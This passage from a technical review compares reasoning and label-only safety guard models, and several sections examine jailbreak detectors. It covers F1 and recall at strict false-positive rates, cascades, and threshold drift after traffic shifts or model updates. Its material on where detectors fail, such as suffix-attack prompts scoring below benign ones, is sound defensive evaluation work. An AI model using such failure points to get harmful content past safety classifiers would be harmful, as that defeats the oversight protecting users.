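A month later, in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na extended the argument to guards that read images as well as text. ResponseGuard, a label-only guard with 2 billion parameters, had an F1 of 77.31 on harmful responses, compared with 76.56 for GuardReasoner-VL, a reasoning guard with 3 billion parameters. Both trained on the same set of about 123,000 examples, with the reasoning removed for ResponseGuard.

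The two guards share training data but differ in base model and training objective, and Na says that this is not a controlled test of reasoning. Two other label-only guards in the paper, trained by a similar recipe on different base models, had F1 scores of 76.69 and 74.75. Changing the base model therefore moved F1 by up to 2.6 points, more than three times ResponseGuard's lead over the reasoning guard.

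The reasoning guard scored higher on harmful prompts, 78.71 to 75.91. The gap was about one point on text and four to five points on the two image sets. Na suspects the guards' image encoders, which neither design adapts during training, are the limiting factor, but didn't train one to test this.

ResponseGuard is fast enough to check a response after every sentence. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. It also interrupted 28.5% of benign answers, so a service that produces 10 million answers, nearly all harmless, would wrongly interrupt about 2.8 million. Na chose this threshold for early interception and acknowledges that recall would be lower in a deployment that can tolerate few false positives. Na reports that the reasoning guard keeps only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% FPR, but doesn't report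 how much recall ResponseGuard would lose.

### What a verdict costs

ResponseGuard took 67.6 milliseconds per verdict on one graphics card, and the reasoning guard, which wrote about 238 tokens, took 10.12 seconds. The claim that ResponseGuard is 150 times faster comes from these two times. An image adds 88 milliseconds, so if the overhead is the same for both guards, the ratio for inputs with images is closer to 65.

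The figure for LeanGuard, about a hundredth of the cost of a reasoning guard, is an estimate. For reasoning of $T$ tokens, Na puts the ratio of costs at

$$(T+1)\cdot\frac{|\theta|}{|\phi|},$$

where $|\theta|$ and $|\phi|$ are the numbers of parameters in the reasoning guard and the encoder. This treats every new token as if the model had to read the whole input again. Real servers store the intermediate results and process each token once. For an input of $n$ tokens, the ratio of computation is then roughly

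$$\frac{n+T}{n}\cdot\frac{|\theta|}{|\phi|}.$$

With 300 input tokens, 250 reasoning tokens and Na's two models (1.24 billion and 395 million parameters), this comes to about 6.

Comparing computation alone understates the delay that reasoning adds, because the guard generates reasoning tokens one at a time while the user waits. A busy server can offset much of this delay by processing many requests at once. With batched requests, Liu and colleagues measured 13.87 milliseconds per query for their 8B label-only guard and 35.77 for GuardReasoner-8B, about 2.6 times as long. Sreedhar and colleagues, who also batched requests, found that reasoning added 171% to the average time, or 35% when they limited the reasoning to one sentence.

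So reasoning might multiply the time per verdict by 3 for an operator who reviews stored conversations in bulk, or by 150 when a single user is waiting for a reply.

### Where reasoning should help most

Na expects reasoning to help when a verdict takes several steps, as it does under a policy with many conditions or exceptions. For example, a guard can't rely on recognising dangerous words to enforce a rule that a bank's chatbot may explain how mortgages work but may recommend one only to customers who have already spoken to an adviser.

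The evidence that reasoning helps guards apply custom policies is mixed. On tests with such policies, Sreedhar and colleagues found an F1 of 87.8 with reasoning and 84.5 without. Nearly all of the gain came from the CoSA benchmark, where reasoning raised F1 from 81.8 to 88.2. CoSA's policies can contradict the guard's training, for instance by allowing violence in a game. On the other benchmark, which covers topics such as financial and tax advice, reasoning raised F1 only from 87.1 to 87.6. With Gemma-3-4B as the base model, the overall gain shrank to 0.3 points.

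Reasoning made little difference to scores on DynaBench, a test set built by Hoover and colleagues, even though its long policies seem well suited to reasoning. The policies have a median of 10 rules and as many as 91. DynaGuard-8B scored 73.1 with reasoning and 72.5 without. When both guards were built on Qwen3-4B, the reasoning guard scored 75.4 and the label-only guard 75.9.

Those two Qwen guards had trained only on custom policies of this kind. On WildGuard's test of ordinary harms, which their training didn't cover, the reasoning guard scored 68.0 and the label-only guard 53.2. Reasoning may therefore help more with an unfamiliar task than with a long list of rules. But the reasoning guard had also trained with reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples, which could explain some of the difference.

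Reasoning learned for one task can also worsen performance on another. GuardReasoner-8B, trained on ordinary harms, had an F1 of 22.0 on DynaBench with reasoning and 51.1 without it.

The best recent evidence that reasoning helps comes from Kazemi Rad and colleagues, who tested AdaGuard, a guard that judges each input against a list of policies supplied by the operator. On categories held out of its training, its overall F1 was 88.2 with reasoning and 86.6 without. The researchers then split the combinations of input and policy into easy and hard, based on disagreement among three models. Reasoning made little difference on the easy combinations. On the hard ones, it added 7 to 9 points for a Gemma model before its reinforcement learning and raised the F1 of a fully trained Nemotron model from 21.8 to 44.9.

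AdaGuard also has an automatic mode, in which it reasons only about the policies it rates as hard. This mode matched the F1 of full reasoning on the new policies and cut average time per input from 11.55 to 7.45 seconds. Answering directly took 2.64 seconds. Near the end of the Gemma model's training, reasoning about the policies rated as hard corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of cases but changed a correct one to a wrong one in about 17%.

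More reasoning isn't reliably better, either. In the same paper, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B had an average F1 of 91.2 on standard safety benchmarks at low reasoning effort, 90.6 at medium and 82.8 at high, while its output grew from about 200 tokens to 1,600.

All of these results are F1 scores at default thresholds, which matters because reasoning may change how often a guard flags prompts. On standard benchmarks, reasoning lowered AdaGuard's F1 slightly on HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, and raised it from 87.3 to 91.7 on XSTest, which has many safe prompts that look unsafe. Flagging fewer prompts would produce the same pattern. It is still unknown whether reasoning improves recall on complicated policies at a 1% FPR.

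### Controls for a fair test

- Train both guards from the same base model on the same inputs and labels. Add a dual-mode guard and run it both ways, which helps to separate the benefit of learning from reasoning from the benefit of writing it out.
- Give both guards the same training budget, and put equal effort into making each one work. GuardReasoner's second training stage added 3.70 GPU-hours to the 6.33 of the first for the 1B model, and the label-only guard got no such stage. Extra training can raise F1 by itself: a longer schedule took LeanGuard from 82.90 to 83.37.
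- Repeat the training with several seeds. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.4 points of F1, it takes about ten runs of each guard to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a point. Recall at 1% FPR probably varies more, so it may need more runs.
- Read the score in the same way from both guards, for example from the probabilities of the same verdict tokens at the same numerical precision. This rules out an encoder as the label-only guard, unless the reasoning guard has a classification layer too.
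- Set each guard's threshold on benign inputs that appear in neither the training data nor the test, then report recall and the realised FPR on the test inputs. Both guards should use the same threshold-setting set, but each needs its own threshold.
- Measure the cost per verdict on the same hardware, both for a single request and under a realistic load, and report the number of tokens each guard writes.

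## Why does reasoning polarise scores, and can the loss be repaired?

A reasoning guard computes its harm score after writing out its reasoning, so the score mostly reflects the conclusion it reached. Mistaken flags then score about as high as correct ones, so a stricter threshold removes both. Some repairs recover part of the lost recall, but on safety data none has clearly beaten a guard that answers directly.

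### One chain out of many

For an input $x$, a label-only guard's harm score is $P(\text{harmful}\mid x)$. A reasoning guard first writes a chain $c$, and its score is $P(\text{harmful}\mid x, c)$. It could have written other chains, and its average score over all of them is

$$\bar{s}(x) = \sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(\text{harmful}\mid x, c).$$

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) applies the same decomposition to a model's answers in general, so an answer can become probable because many different chains support it.

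Suppose 90% of the reasoning chains a guard model could generate for a benign prompt end in a verdict of "harmful". The prompt's average score is about 0.9, but each chain reaches a definite verdict, so a single run gives a score near 1 nine times out of ten and near 0 otherwise. A harmful prompt for which every chain ends in that verdict also scores near 1. The average would rank the harmful prompt higher, but a single run usually gives both prompts nearly the same score.

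Polarising the scores does no harm if it preserves their order, because recall at a fixed FPR depends only on that order. However, a reasoning chain can raise a benign input's score as high as a harmful input's.

Training probably adds to this. Every reasoning chain in GuardReasoner's training data supports the correct label. A guard trained on this data learns to repeat the chain's conclusion with near certainty, because it has no examples of chains that reach the wrong conclusion.

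### Scores during the reasoning

Chegini and colleagues tracked how the harm score changes during reasoning by cutting a model's reasoning off after each token and measuring the score at that point. For one benign ToxicChat prompt, Llama-3-8B's probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. The average score over false positives also rose steadily to near certainty in each of four settings, three on safety data and one on hallucinations.

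Some rise was inevitable, because an input only counts as a false positive if its final score is above 0.5. The study doesn't plot the same curve for correct flags, which would show whether their final scores are higher. The prompt whose score rose from 9% to 99% may also be unusual. Of the 453 benign inputs that Llama-3-8B flagged with reasoning, it had already flagged 390 without reasoning, so only 63 were new false positives.

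The distribution of all scores is less open to this objection. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned guard's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, while without it many lay between 0.3 and 0.7. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports an even sharper split for GuardReasoner-VL, with 99.8% of scores at 0 or 1. (The model ran in BF16, so rounding may have created some of the scores of exactly 1.)

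### Evidence from outside safety

The best evidence that the chain's conclusion causes the overconfidence comes from models that answer questions about images. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measures how well a model's confidence ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On 3,900 general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 0.498 without reasoning to 0.141 with it.

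They then masked every mention of the final answer in the chain, kept the answer itself fixed, and recomputed its probability. The ranking score recovered to 0.475. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Long chains don't explain the loss, because longer chains were associated with lower confidence.

Models that grade text show a similar narrowing. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o rate responses on a nine-point scale and measured how widely its probability was spread across the ratings. On one benchmark, reasoning cut the average standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's length. They attribute this to the model committing to one chain of reasoning.

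Guards can also be overconfident without reasoning. *Safety Reconstructed* counts how often guards are wrong with more than 90% confidence, and finds a high rate for Qwen3Guard, which doesn't reason.

More reasoning doesn't always cost recall either. Ovalle and colleagues ran several models at two levels of reasoning effort and measured recall at a 5% FPR:

| Model | Requests, lower effort | Requests, highest effort | Responses, lower effort | Responses, highest effort |
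|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 55.1% | 46.6% | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.6% | 66.1% | 57.2% | 39.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 41.2% | 51.2% | 39.6% | 48.3% |

GLM is the most interesting case because it generated only about 20 tokens per item at low effort, compared with 930 at the highest. This is close to comparing direct answers with reasoning, and GLM scored about 9 to 10 points higher with reasoning. Reasoning may have helped it apply the policy more accurately, by enough to outweigh the polarisation. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS-Safeguard models also did better at high effort, but the runs being compared used different serving software.

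### Does the guard settle its verdict before it reasons?

Na argues that a guard model's reasoning chain mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, sampling several chains and taking a majority vote changed the verdict on 5.08% of inputs. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, two chains for the same input disagreed on 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images.

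Na also fitted a linear probe to the guard's activations at the point where it gives its verdict. The probe gave a confidence of about 0.67 that the input was harmful, both near the start of the reasoning chain and at the verdict.

A flat 0.67 seems to contradict a rise from 9% to 99%, but the two experiments measured different things.

- Chegini and colleagues used Llama and Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, most of them without guard training. Na used a small guard trained on GuardReasoner's chains.
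- Chegini and colleagues read the probability of the verdict tokens, and Na read a probe. The probe's 0.67 at the verdict is far from the near-certain scores that reasoning guards usually give there, so it doesn't track the harm score.
- Chegini and colleagues averaged over false positives only. Na didn't select inputs by whether the guard got them wrong, and a flat average can hide scores that rise on some inputs and fall on others.

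The agreement between resampled chains doesn't show that the verdict came before the reasoning, because every chain could change the guard's initial verdict in the same way. In the data from Chegini and colleagues, turning reasoning on changed about 10% of Qwen2.5-14B's safety verdicts (1,418 of 14,022), so the reasoning often mattered for that model.

Both accounts can be partly true. A guard may lean towards a verdict from the start and then become more certain of it as it writes. This would leave most verdicts unchanged but remove the score differences needed to set a strict threshold.

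### Averaging the two modes

The simplest repair is to run the guard with and without reasoning and average the two harm scores. On the hallucination set CovidQA, averaging gave QwQ-32B 79.2% recall at 1% FPR, compared with 70.6% with reasoning alone and 26.6% without reasoning.

If the reasoning score $r$ is always 0 or 1, averaging it with the direct score $d$ to get $(r+d)/2$ ranks every input that the reasoning mode flags at or above every input it passes. The direct score decides the order within each group. QwQ-32B's reasoning flagged only 2.4% of CovidQA's benign answers, so the direct score had to remove just over half of those flagged answers to reach a 1% false-positive rate.

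On safety data the direct score has much more to do. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 11.3% of benign inputs with reasoning, so about nine-tenths of those flags have to go. These are average recall figures at 1% FPR over the nine safety sets:

| Model | Without reasoning | Average of both modes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.6% | 33.9% |
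| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.1% | 33.0% |

Chegini and colleagues say that averaging consistently matches or beats the better mode. This fairly describes their hallucination results, but on safety data averaging lowered recall for two of the five models and raised it by at most 1.3 points for the others. An operator would have to generate a full reasoning chain for every request and would get roughly the same recall as the direct mode. Averaging does improve accuracy, which for Qwen2.5-32B rose from 80.5% without reasoning to 82.2%.

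### Asking the guard to be certain

Chegini and colleagues also instructed models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least X% certain, with X ranging from 60 to 99. With reasoning on, requiring 90% certainty raised recall at 1% FPR on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think.

The instruction must have changed how the models ranked the inputs, because lowering every score by the same amount would not have affected these figures. Perhaps it led to more careful reasoning about doubtful cases. The direct mode gained less from the instruction but still had higher recall overall. An operator who tries this should choose the percentage on separate data, because picking the best of several settings on the test set will overstate its performance.

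A guard can also state its confidence in words. When Chegini and colleagues used QwQ-32B's stated confidence as the score, average recall at 1% FPR was 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without. Token probabilities from the same prompt gave 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without.

The stated numbers gave zero recall on four of the nine sets with reasoning and on five without reasoning, probably because of ties. Yet the two kinds of score ranked inputs similarly overall, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. That correlation, like AUROC, depends little on the few highest-scoring benign inputs.

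Stated confidence wasn't always worse than the token score. On the OpenAI Moderation prompts, stated confidence with reasoning had a recall of 29.0%, while the token score had a recall of 6.7% with reasoning and 23.2% without it.

Training may make stated scores more useful. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a guard that learns to output a risk score from 0 to 100. It suggests either fixed thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies, or the threshold with the best F1 on a labelled sample. Neither method sets an FPR, so an operator with a false-positive limit would still have to choose a threshold using benign inputs.

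### Sampling several chains

Averaging scores over sampled chains addresses the cause more directly, because it estimates $\bar{s}(x)$. Suppose a guard generates 20 chains for each input. If 18 chains flag a benign input, that input scores 0.90, and if all 20 flag a harmful input, that one scores 1.00. A threshold of 0.95 then flags only the harmful input, although a single chain would probably have given both a score near 1.

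The benign input can still exceed the threshold by chance. If each chain flags it with probability 0.9, all 20 will flag it with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

A hypothetical test has 1,000 benign and 1,000 harmful inputs. The chance that a chain flags an input is 90% for 50 of the benign inputs, 99% for 800 of the harmful ones, and zero for the rest. A single chain flags about 45 benign and 792 harmful inputs, all with scores near 1, so the FPR is 4.5% and a higher threshold can't reliably lower it. Requiring all 20 chains to agree flags about 6 benign and 654 harmful inputs, which lowers the FPR to 0.6% and recall from 79% to 65%.

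Twenty chains of 250 tokens use 5,000 tokens per verdict. A server can generate them in parallel, which limits the delay but not the computation. If the guard flags an input only when all 20 chains find it unsafe, it can instead generate them one at a time and stop at the first that finds the input safe. The decisions are the same, and the benign inputs in this example need about 1.4 chains on average.

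None of this helps with a benign input that every chain flags. Na's low rates of disagreement suggest that such inputs may be common, but they aren't conclusive. Two chains disagree about an input with probability $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the chance that a chain flags it. In the hypothetical test, this probability averages only 1.2% over all inputs, about half the rate Na measured on text, yet sampling still helps a great deal. Na doesn't separately report the relevant rate, which is how often chains disagree about the benign inputs that the guard flags.

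Researchers don't seem to have tested this repair on guards at a strict FPR. The nearest test is by Welch and colleagues, who sampled 10 answers per question and used the share that agreed with the majority as the confidence. These are the ranking scores for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Data set | Token probability, no reasoning | Token probability, with reasoning | Agreement over 10 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
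| MathVista (mathematics) | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.684 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert questions) | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.434 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.478 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds of cats and dogs) | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.264 |

Agreement between chains beat the reasoning model's token probability on all four sets. Compared with the model that didn't reason, it was clearly better only on mathematics, and it was far worse on pet breeds. Recognising a harmful request is arguably more like recognising a breed than solving an equation, so ten chains might rank requests less well than one direct answer.

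### Training for calibrated confidence

Another approach is to train the guard not to be overconfident. *RSafe* (2025) trains a reasoning guard by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the correct label and the required format. Suppose that after some reasoning an input has a probability $p$ of being harmful, and the guard answers "unsafe" with probability $\pi$. Its expected reward for the label is

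$$p\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\pi.$$

The expected reward rises with $\pi$ whenever $p$ is above one half, so the best choice is $\pi = 1$ even if $p$ is only 0.6. Rewarding only correctness therefore pushes verdict probabilities towards 0 or 1.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence after reasoning and adds a Brier penalty to the reward, equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not). A model that is right 80% of the time receives an average penalty of 0.20 if it always claims 100% confidence and 0.16 if it always claims 80%. In the paper's experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made confidence less reliable, and adding the penalty made it more reliable. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

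*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that changing the weight of the Brier penalty traded accuracy against calibration without reliably improving both. Its method instead rewards a model for giving higher confidence to partial reasoning chains that are more likely to lead to a correct answer. This is closer to what a safety classifier needs, because its detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate depends on how well it ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones.

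*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to estimate its confidence both before and after reasoning, with a separate target for each. The first estimate is how likely the model is to solve the problem across the chains it might write, and the second is how likely the answer it reached is to be correct. It would be worth training a guard to predict, before it reasons, how many of its chains would flag an input, since this might give something like the 20-chain average for the compute of one chain.

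These training methods come mainly from work on question answering and mathematics. Better calibration doesn't necessarily improve recall at 1% FPR. A guard that gives 0.9 to everything it flags is perfectly calibrated if 90% of those inputs are harmful, but its scores can't be used to rank them. Correcting the scores afterwards also has limits. Kazemi Rad and colleagues point out that calibration based on decision-token probabilities becomes almost a constant shift when those probabilities are saturated.

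### Using reasoning as a second stage

In a cascade, a label-only guard that needs little compute screens all traffic, and a reasoning guard checks only what the first one flags. The operator controls the FPR mainly through the first guard's threshold, so the reasoning guard can use its default verdict and its polarised scores matter less.

Let the first guard have false-positive rate $F_1$ and recall $T_1$. Among the benign inputs it flags, the reasoning guard also flags a share $f$, and among the harmful ones a share $t$. The system blocks an input only if both guards flag it, so

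$$\text{FPR} = F_1 f, \qquad \text{recall} = T_1 t.$$

Take 10 million requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and let $F_1 = 5\%$, $T_1 = 90\%$, $f = 10\%$ and $t = 85\%$.

| | Benign | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 9,990,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the first guard | 499,500 | 9,000 |
| Flagged by both guards | 49,950 | 7,650 |

The combined FPR is 0.5% and recall is 76.5%. The reasoning guard handles about 5% of the traffic. At the latencies Na measured for the two kinds of guard (about 0.07 and 10 seconds), the average check would take about 0.58 seconds. But 98% of what the first guard flags is benign, so nearly all the people who wait 10 seconds are harmless users.

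The rates $f$ and $t$ are conditional, and using the reasoning guard's ordinary rates in their place can give badly wrong answers. Suppose the reasoning guard flags 2% of all benign requests. Multiplying 5% by 2% gives a combined FPR of 0.1%, a fifth of the actual rate in this example, because both guards tend to wrongly flag the same requests. If the first guard also flagged every benign request that the reasoning guard flags, the combined FPR would be 2%. In the *PGuard* test described in the first section, the reviewing guard upheld 26% of the probe's flags on ordinary responses.

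A cascade also has to outperform the first guard used alone. If raising the label-only guard's threshold gives an FPR of 0.5% and a recall of 80%, the cascade in this example is slower and catches less.

Some of the loss comes from letting the reasoning guard overrule flags that were obviously correct. The operator can avoid this with two thresholds: the first guard blocks everything above the upper one, passes everything below the lower one, and refers the middle band. If $u_h$ and $m_h$ are the shares of harmful inputs in the top group and the middle band, and $u_b$ and $m_b$ the same shares for benign inputs, then

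$$\text{recall} = u_h + m_h t, \qquad \text{FPR} = u_b + m_b f,$$

where $t$ and $f$ now refer to the middle band.

In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na proposes an arrangement of this kind, with uncertain cases going to a reasoning guard or a person. The label-only ResponseGuard had an error rate of 17.2% on all cases, but 5.5% after the half it was least confident about were set aside. Its error rate on that half must have been about 29%. Na didn't test whether a reasoning guard would do better on those cases.

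Sending half of all traffic to a second guard would also remove most of the savings. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a separate model to predict whether a guard's verdict is correct. On 13 pooled data sets, that model could accept only about 36% of Qwen3Guard's verdicts while keeping errors among the accepted verdicts to at most 10%. Ordinary traffic contains fewer hard cases than these benchmarks, so an operator would probably have to send a smaller share to the second guard.

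An operator should measure the FPR of the whole cascade, which requires a lot of benign data. If the first guard flags 5% of benign inputs, the operator needs 20,000 of them to send 1,000 to the reasoning guard.

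## Does a threshold chosen in testing keep its false-positive rate in use?

A threshold chosen in testing often does not keep its false-positive rate in use. Thresholds that flagged 1% or 5% of benign prompts in testing have later flagged several times that share when the prompts changed, or when developers updated the model whose activations the classifier reads. AUROC usually did not predict these increases.

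A guard can do badly at a strict threshold because it scores too many benign inputs above harmful ones. No threshold then gives both few false alarms and good recall, and only a better guard fixes this ranking failure. In a threshold failure, the guard ranks inputs well but the threshold is wrong for the scores it now produces, so the operator only has to move the threshold.

When evaluators choose the threshold on the test set itself, recall at 1% FPR doesn't show whether that threshold would keep its false-positive rate on other data. Suppose every input in benchmark B, benign or harmful, scores 0.2 higher than its counterpart in benchmark A. Recall at 1% FPR is the same on both if the threshold is chosen separately for each. But an operator who sets the threshold on A and then receives traffic like B could get many more false positives than planned.

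### How a modest shift becomes a large error

Suppose a guard's benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A 1% false-positive rate then needs a threshold of 2.326. If something raises all benign scores by $\delta$ and the threshold stays put, the rate becomes

$$\text{FPR} = 1-\Phi(2.326-\delta),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. For $\delta = 1.3$ this is $1-\Phi(1.026)$, or about 15%.

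If harmful scores have the same spread and a mean that is higher by $\mu$, AUROC is $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{2})$. It depends only on the distance between the two groups, so a shift that moves both equally leaves it unchanged. With $\mu = 1.96$, AUROC is 0.917 in every row of this table:

| Shift in all scores (standard deviations) | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.04% | 8.6% |
| −0.5 | 0.24% | 19.3% |
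| 0 | 1.0% | 35.7% |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 55.3% |
| +1.0 | 9.2% | 73.7% |
| +1.3 | 15.2% | 82.5% |

Upward shifts in scores raise recall, so someone who rechecked the guard only on harmful prompts would think it had improved. The stricter the threshold, the smaller the shift that doubles its false-positive rate. A 5% rate doubles with a shift of 0.36 standard deviations, a 1% rate with 0.27 and a 0.1% rate with 0.21. A wider spread of benign scores also raises the rate. If their standard deviation grows by a fifth and their mean stays the same, a 1% false-positive rate becomes 2.6%.

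### From curated instructions to real prompts

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well thresholds carry over from tidy test data to real prompts. Four of its five detectors look for jailbreaks in a model's internal signals. MTK compares a prompt's representation at each layer with those of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts, GradSafe uses gradients, HiddenDetect uses hidden states, and the fourth is a linear probe. The fifth detector, a baseline, measures perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under a language model. The researchers ran all five on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, against twelve families of jailbreak.

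They first set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. On benign ToxicChat prompts, MTK's realised FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. On WildChat, the realised FPR was above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. These are the results for Llama 2, with recall averaged over the twelve families:

| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat | FPR on WildChat | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold |
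|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 20.0% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 9.6% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 15.6% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

With the threshold set on Dolly, MTK seems to catch nearly every attack, but it also flags almost a quarter of the benign ToxicChat prompts. When the threshold is set on ToxicChat instead, the actual false-positive rate is 5.4% and recall drops to 57%.

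A threshold set on 200 prompts is imprecise, so some of these rates could have reached about 9% by chance, but most were higher. Tehabsim and colleagues also set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly one, and the FPR stayed lower than with Dolly, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. MTK and the linear probe are especially vulnerable to this problem because their benign reference examples include 300 other Dolly prompts, so they score new Dolly prompts as unusually safe. That can't be the whole explanation, because GradSafe has no such link to Dolly, yet on the Mistral model it flagged 30.4% of the ToxicChat prompts, the highest rate of all.

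Setting the threshold on real prompts exposed a different problem: a small change in FPR could greatly change how many attacks were caught. SAA is a family of attacks that add a suffix to a harmful request. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for this family but caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a realised FPR of 5.4%. With a threshold that raised the FPR to 7.6%, it caught all of them. On the benign test set of 500 prompts, that meant flagging 38 prompts instead of 27. The SAA prompts nearly all contain the same request, and their scores probably bunch together, so a threshold tends to catch almost all of them or almost none.

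An operator with a 5% false-positive limit can't fix this failure by moving the threshold, because about one benign prompt in twenty scores higher than most of the attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues call it an operating-point failure because the AUROC is high, but it is better described as a ranking failure in the low-false-positive part of the ROC curve, which barely affects AUROC. The linear probe's failure on SAA is easier to see on Llama 3, where its AUROC is only 0.586.

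When thresholds were set for a 1% false-positive rate, the actual rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.0% (2 to 10 wrongly flagged prompts), even though the thresholds and the test prompts both came from ToxicChat. At this target, the linear probe on Llama 3 had the highest average recall of any detector that reads internal signals, 41.6%. MTK had the highest average AUROC on that model, 0.962, but its recall was 17.4%. All four chat models tested date from 2023 or 2024, so the recall figures may not hold for current models.

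### Updating the model beneath a probe

A probe's input is the activations of the model it protects, so its scores can change when that model is updated, even if users keep sending the same prompts. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on open models with up to 9 billion parameters and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the model with an updated version, kept the probe and threshold unchanged, and measured the false-positive rate again.

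They made 18 comparisons in two phases and counted the cases in which the FPR at least doubled or fell to half or less.

| | Comparisons | At least doubled | Halved or lower | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Phase 2 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The largest increase in false-positive rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model. AUROC changed by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 comparisons. Recall rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, close to the rise from 35.7% to 82.5% in the calculation above.

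The opposite happened when version 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-tuned model replaced version 0.1. The FPR fell to about a twentieth of its earlier level, but recall also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator who monitored only false positives would have seen an improvement and missed the drop in recall.

Phase 2 is probably the better guide to production. Eight of the nine Phase 1 comparisons replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version, which few operators would do with a guard already in use, and the models received raw prompts without their usual chat formatting. Phase 2 covered updates to models that were already instruction-tuned, plus one first step from a base model, and Shire and Kim fixed the rule for choosing these updates before they had any Phase 2 evaluation scores. The two Phase 2 updates that doubled the FPR also changed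 the text around the prompt, such as the default system message. Shire and Kim can't separate the effect of the new text from that of the new weights, but an operator should treat a new prompt template as an update.

Small fine-tunes of one Mistral model suggest that safety training disrupts a probe's false-positive rate more than general instruction training does. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the worst layer's false-positive rate was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences, the worst layer's rate was 21 times its target. Shire and Kim think safety training moves benign prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful, though they don't claim to have shown it.

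Most of the change in FPR came from changes in the mean and spread of the benign scores. Shire and Kim rescaled the old scores to the new mean and standard deviation and compared the resulting FPR with the actual FPR. The predicted change was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of the 63 combinations of update and layer in Phase 2. The prediction was that close in 17 of the 22 cases where the FPR had moved substantially, compared with 9 when they adjusted only the mean.

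An operator can detect a change in the false-positive rate (FPR) by running stored benign prompts through the updated model and counting the flags. Over 156 combinations of update and layer in Phase 1, this count identified 93.6% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved, compared with 1.9% for a check based on AUROC. The count also correctly cleared 88.6% of the other cases.

Shire and Kim corrected the false-positive rate simply by rescoring 1,000 stored benign prompts with the new model and recomputing the 1% threshold. This brought the average FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in all nine Phase 1 comparisons. The method needs no new labels, but it does need the stored prompts, because their old scores can't be used to set a threshold for the new model. Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the old recall. In the worst Mistral case, recall was 35.1% after the reset,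 compared with 39.6% originally.

They also tried using unlabelled traffic to carry the threshold over, setting it so that the same share of requests was flagged before and after the update. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after. When the harmful share rose to 5%, keeping the flagged share constant required a higher threshold, and recall on the Aegis prompts fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%.

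### Does this happen to complete guards?

A complete guard with its own weights that reads only prompts gives the same scores whichever model it protects, so the failure Shire and Kim describe can't affect it in that form. Changes in traffic can still affect it, as Xiao found with DonkeyRail. With a second model, the realised FPR on new replies was 35.9%, even higher than with GPT-6 Luna.

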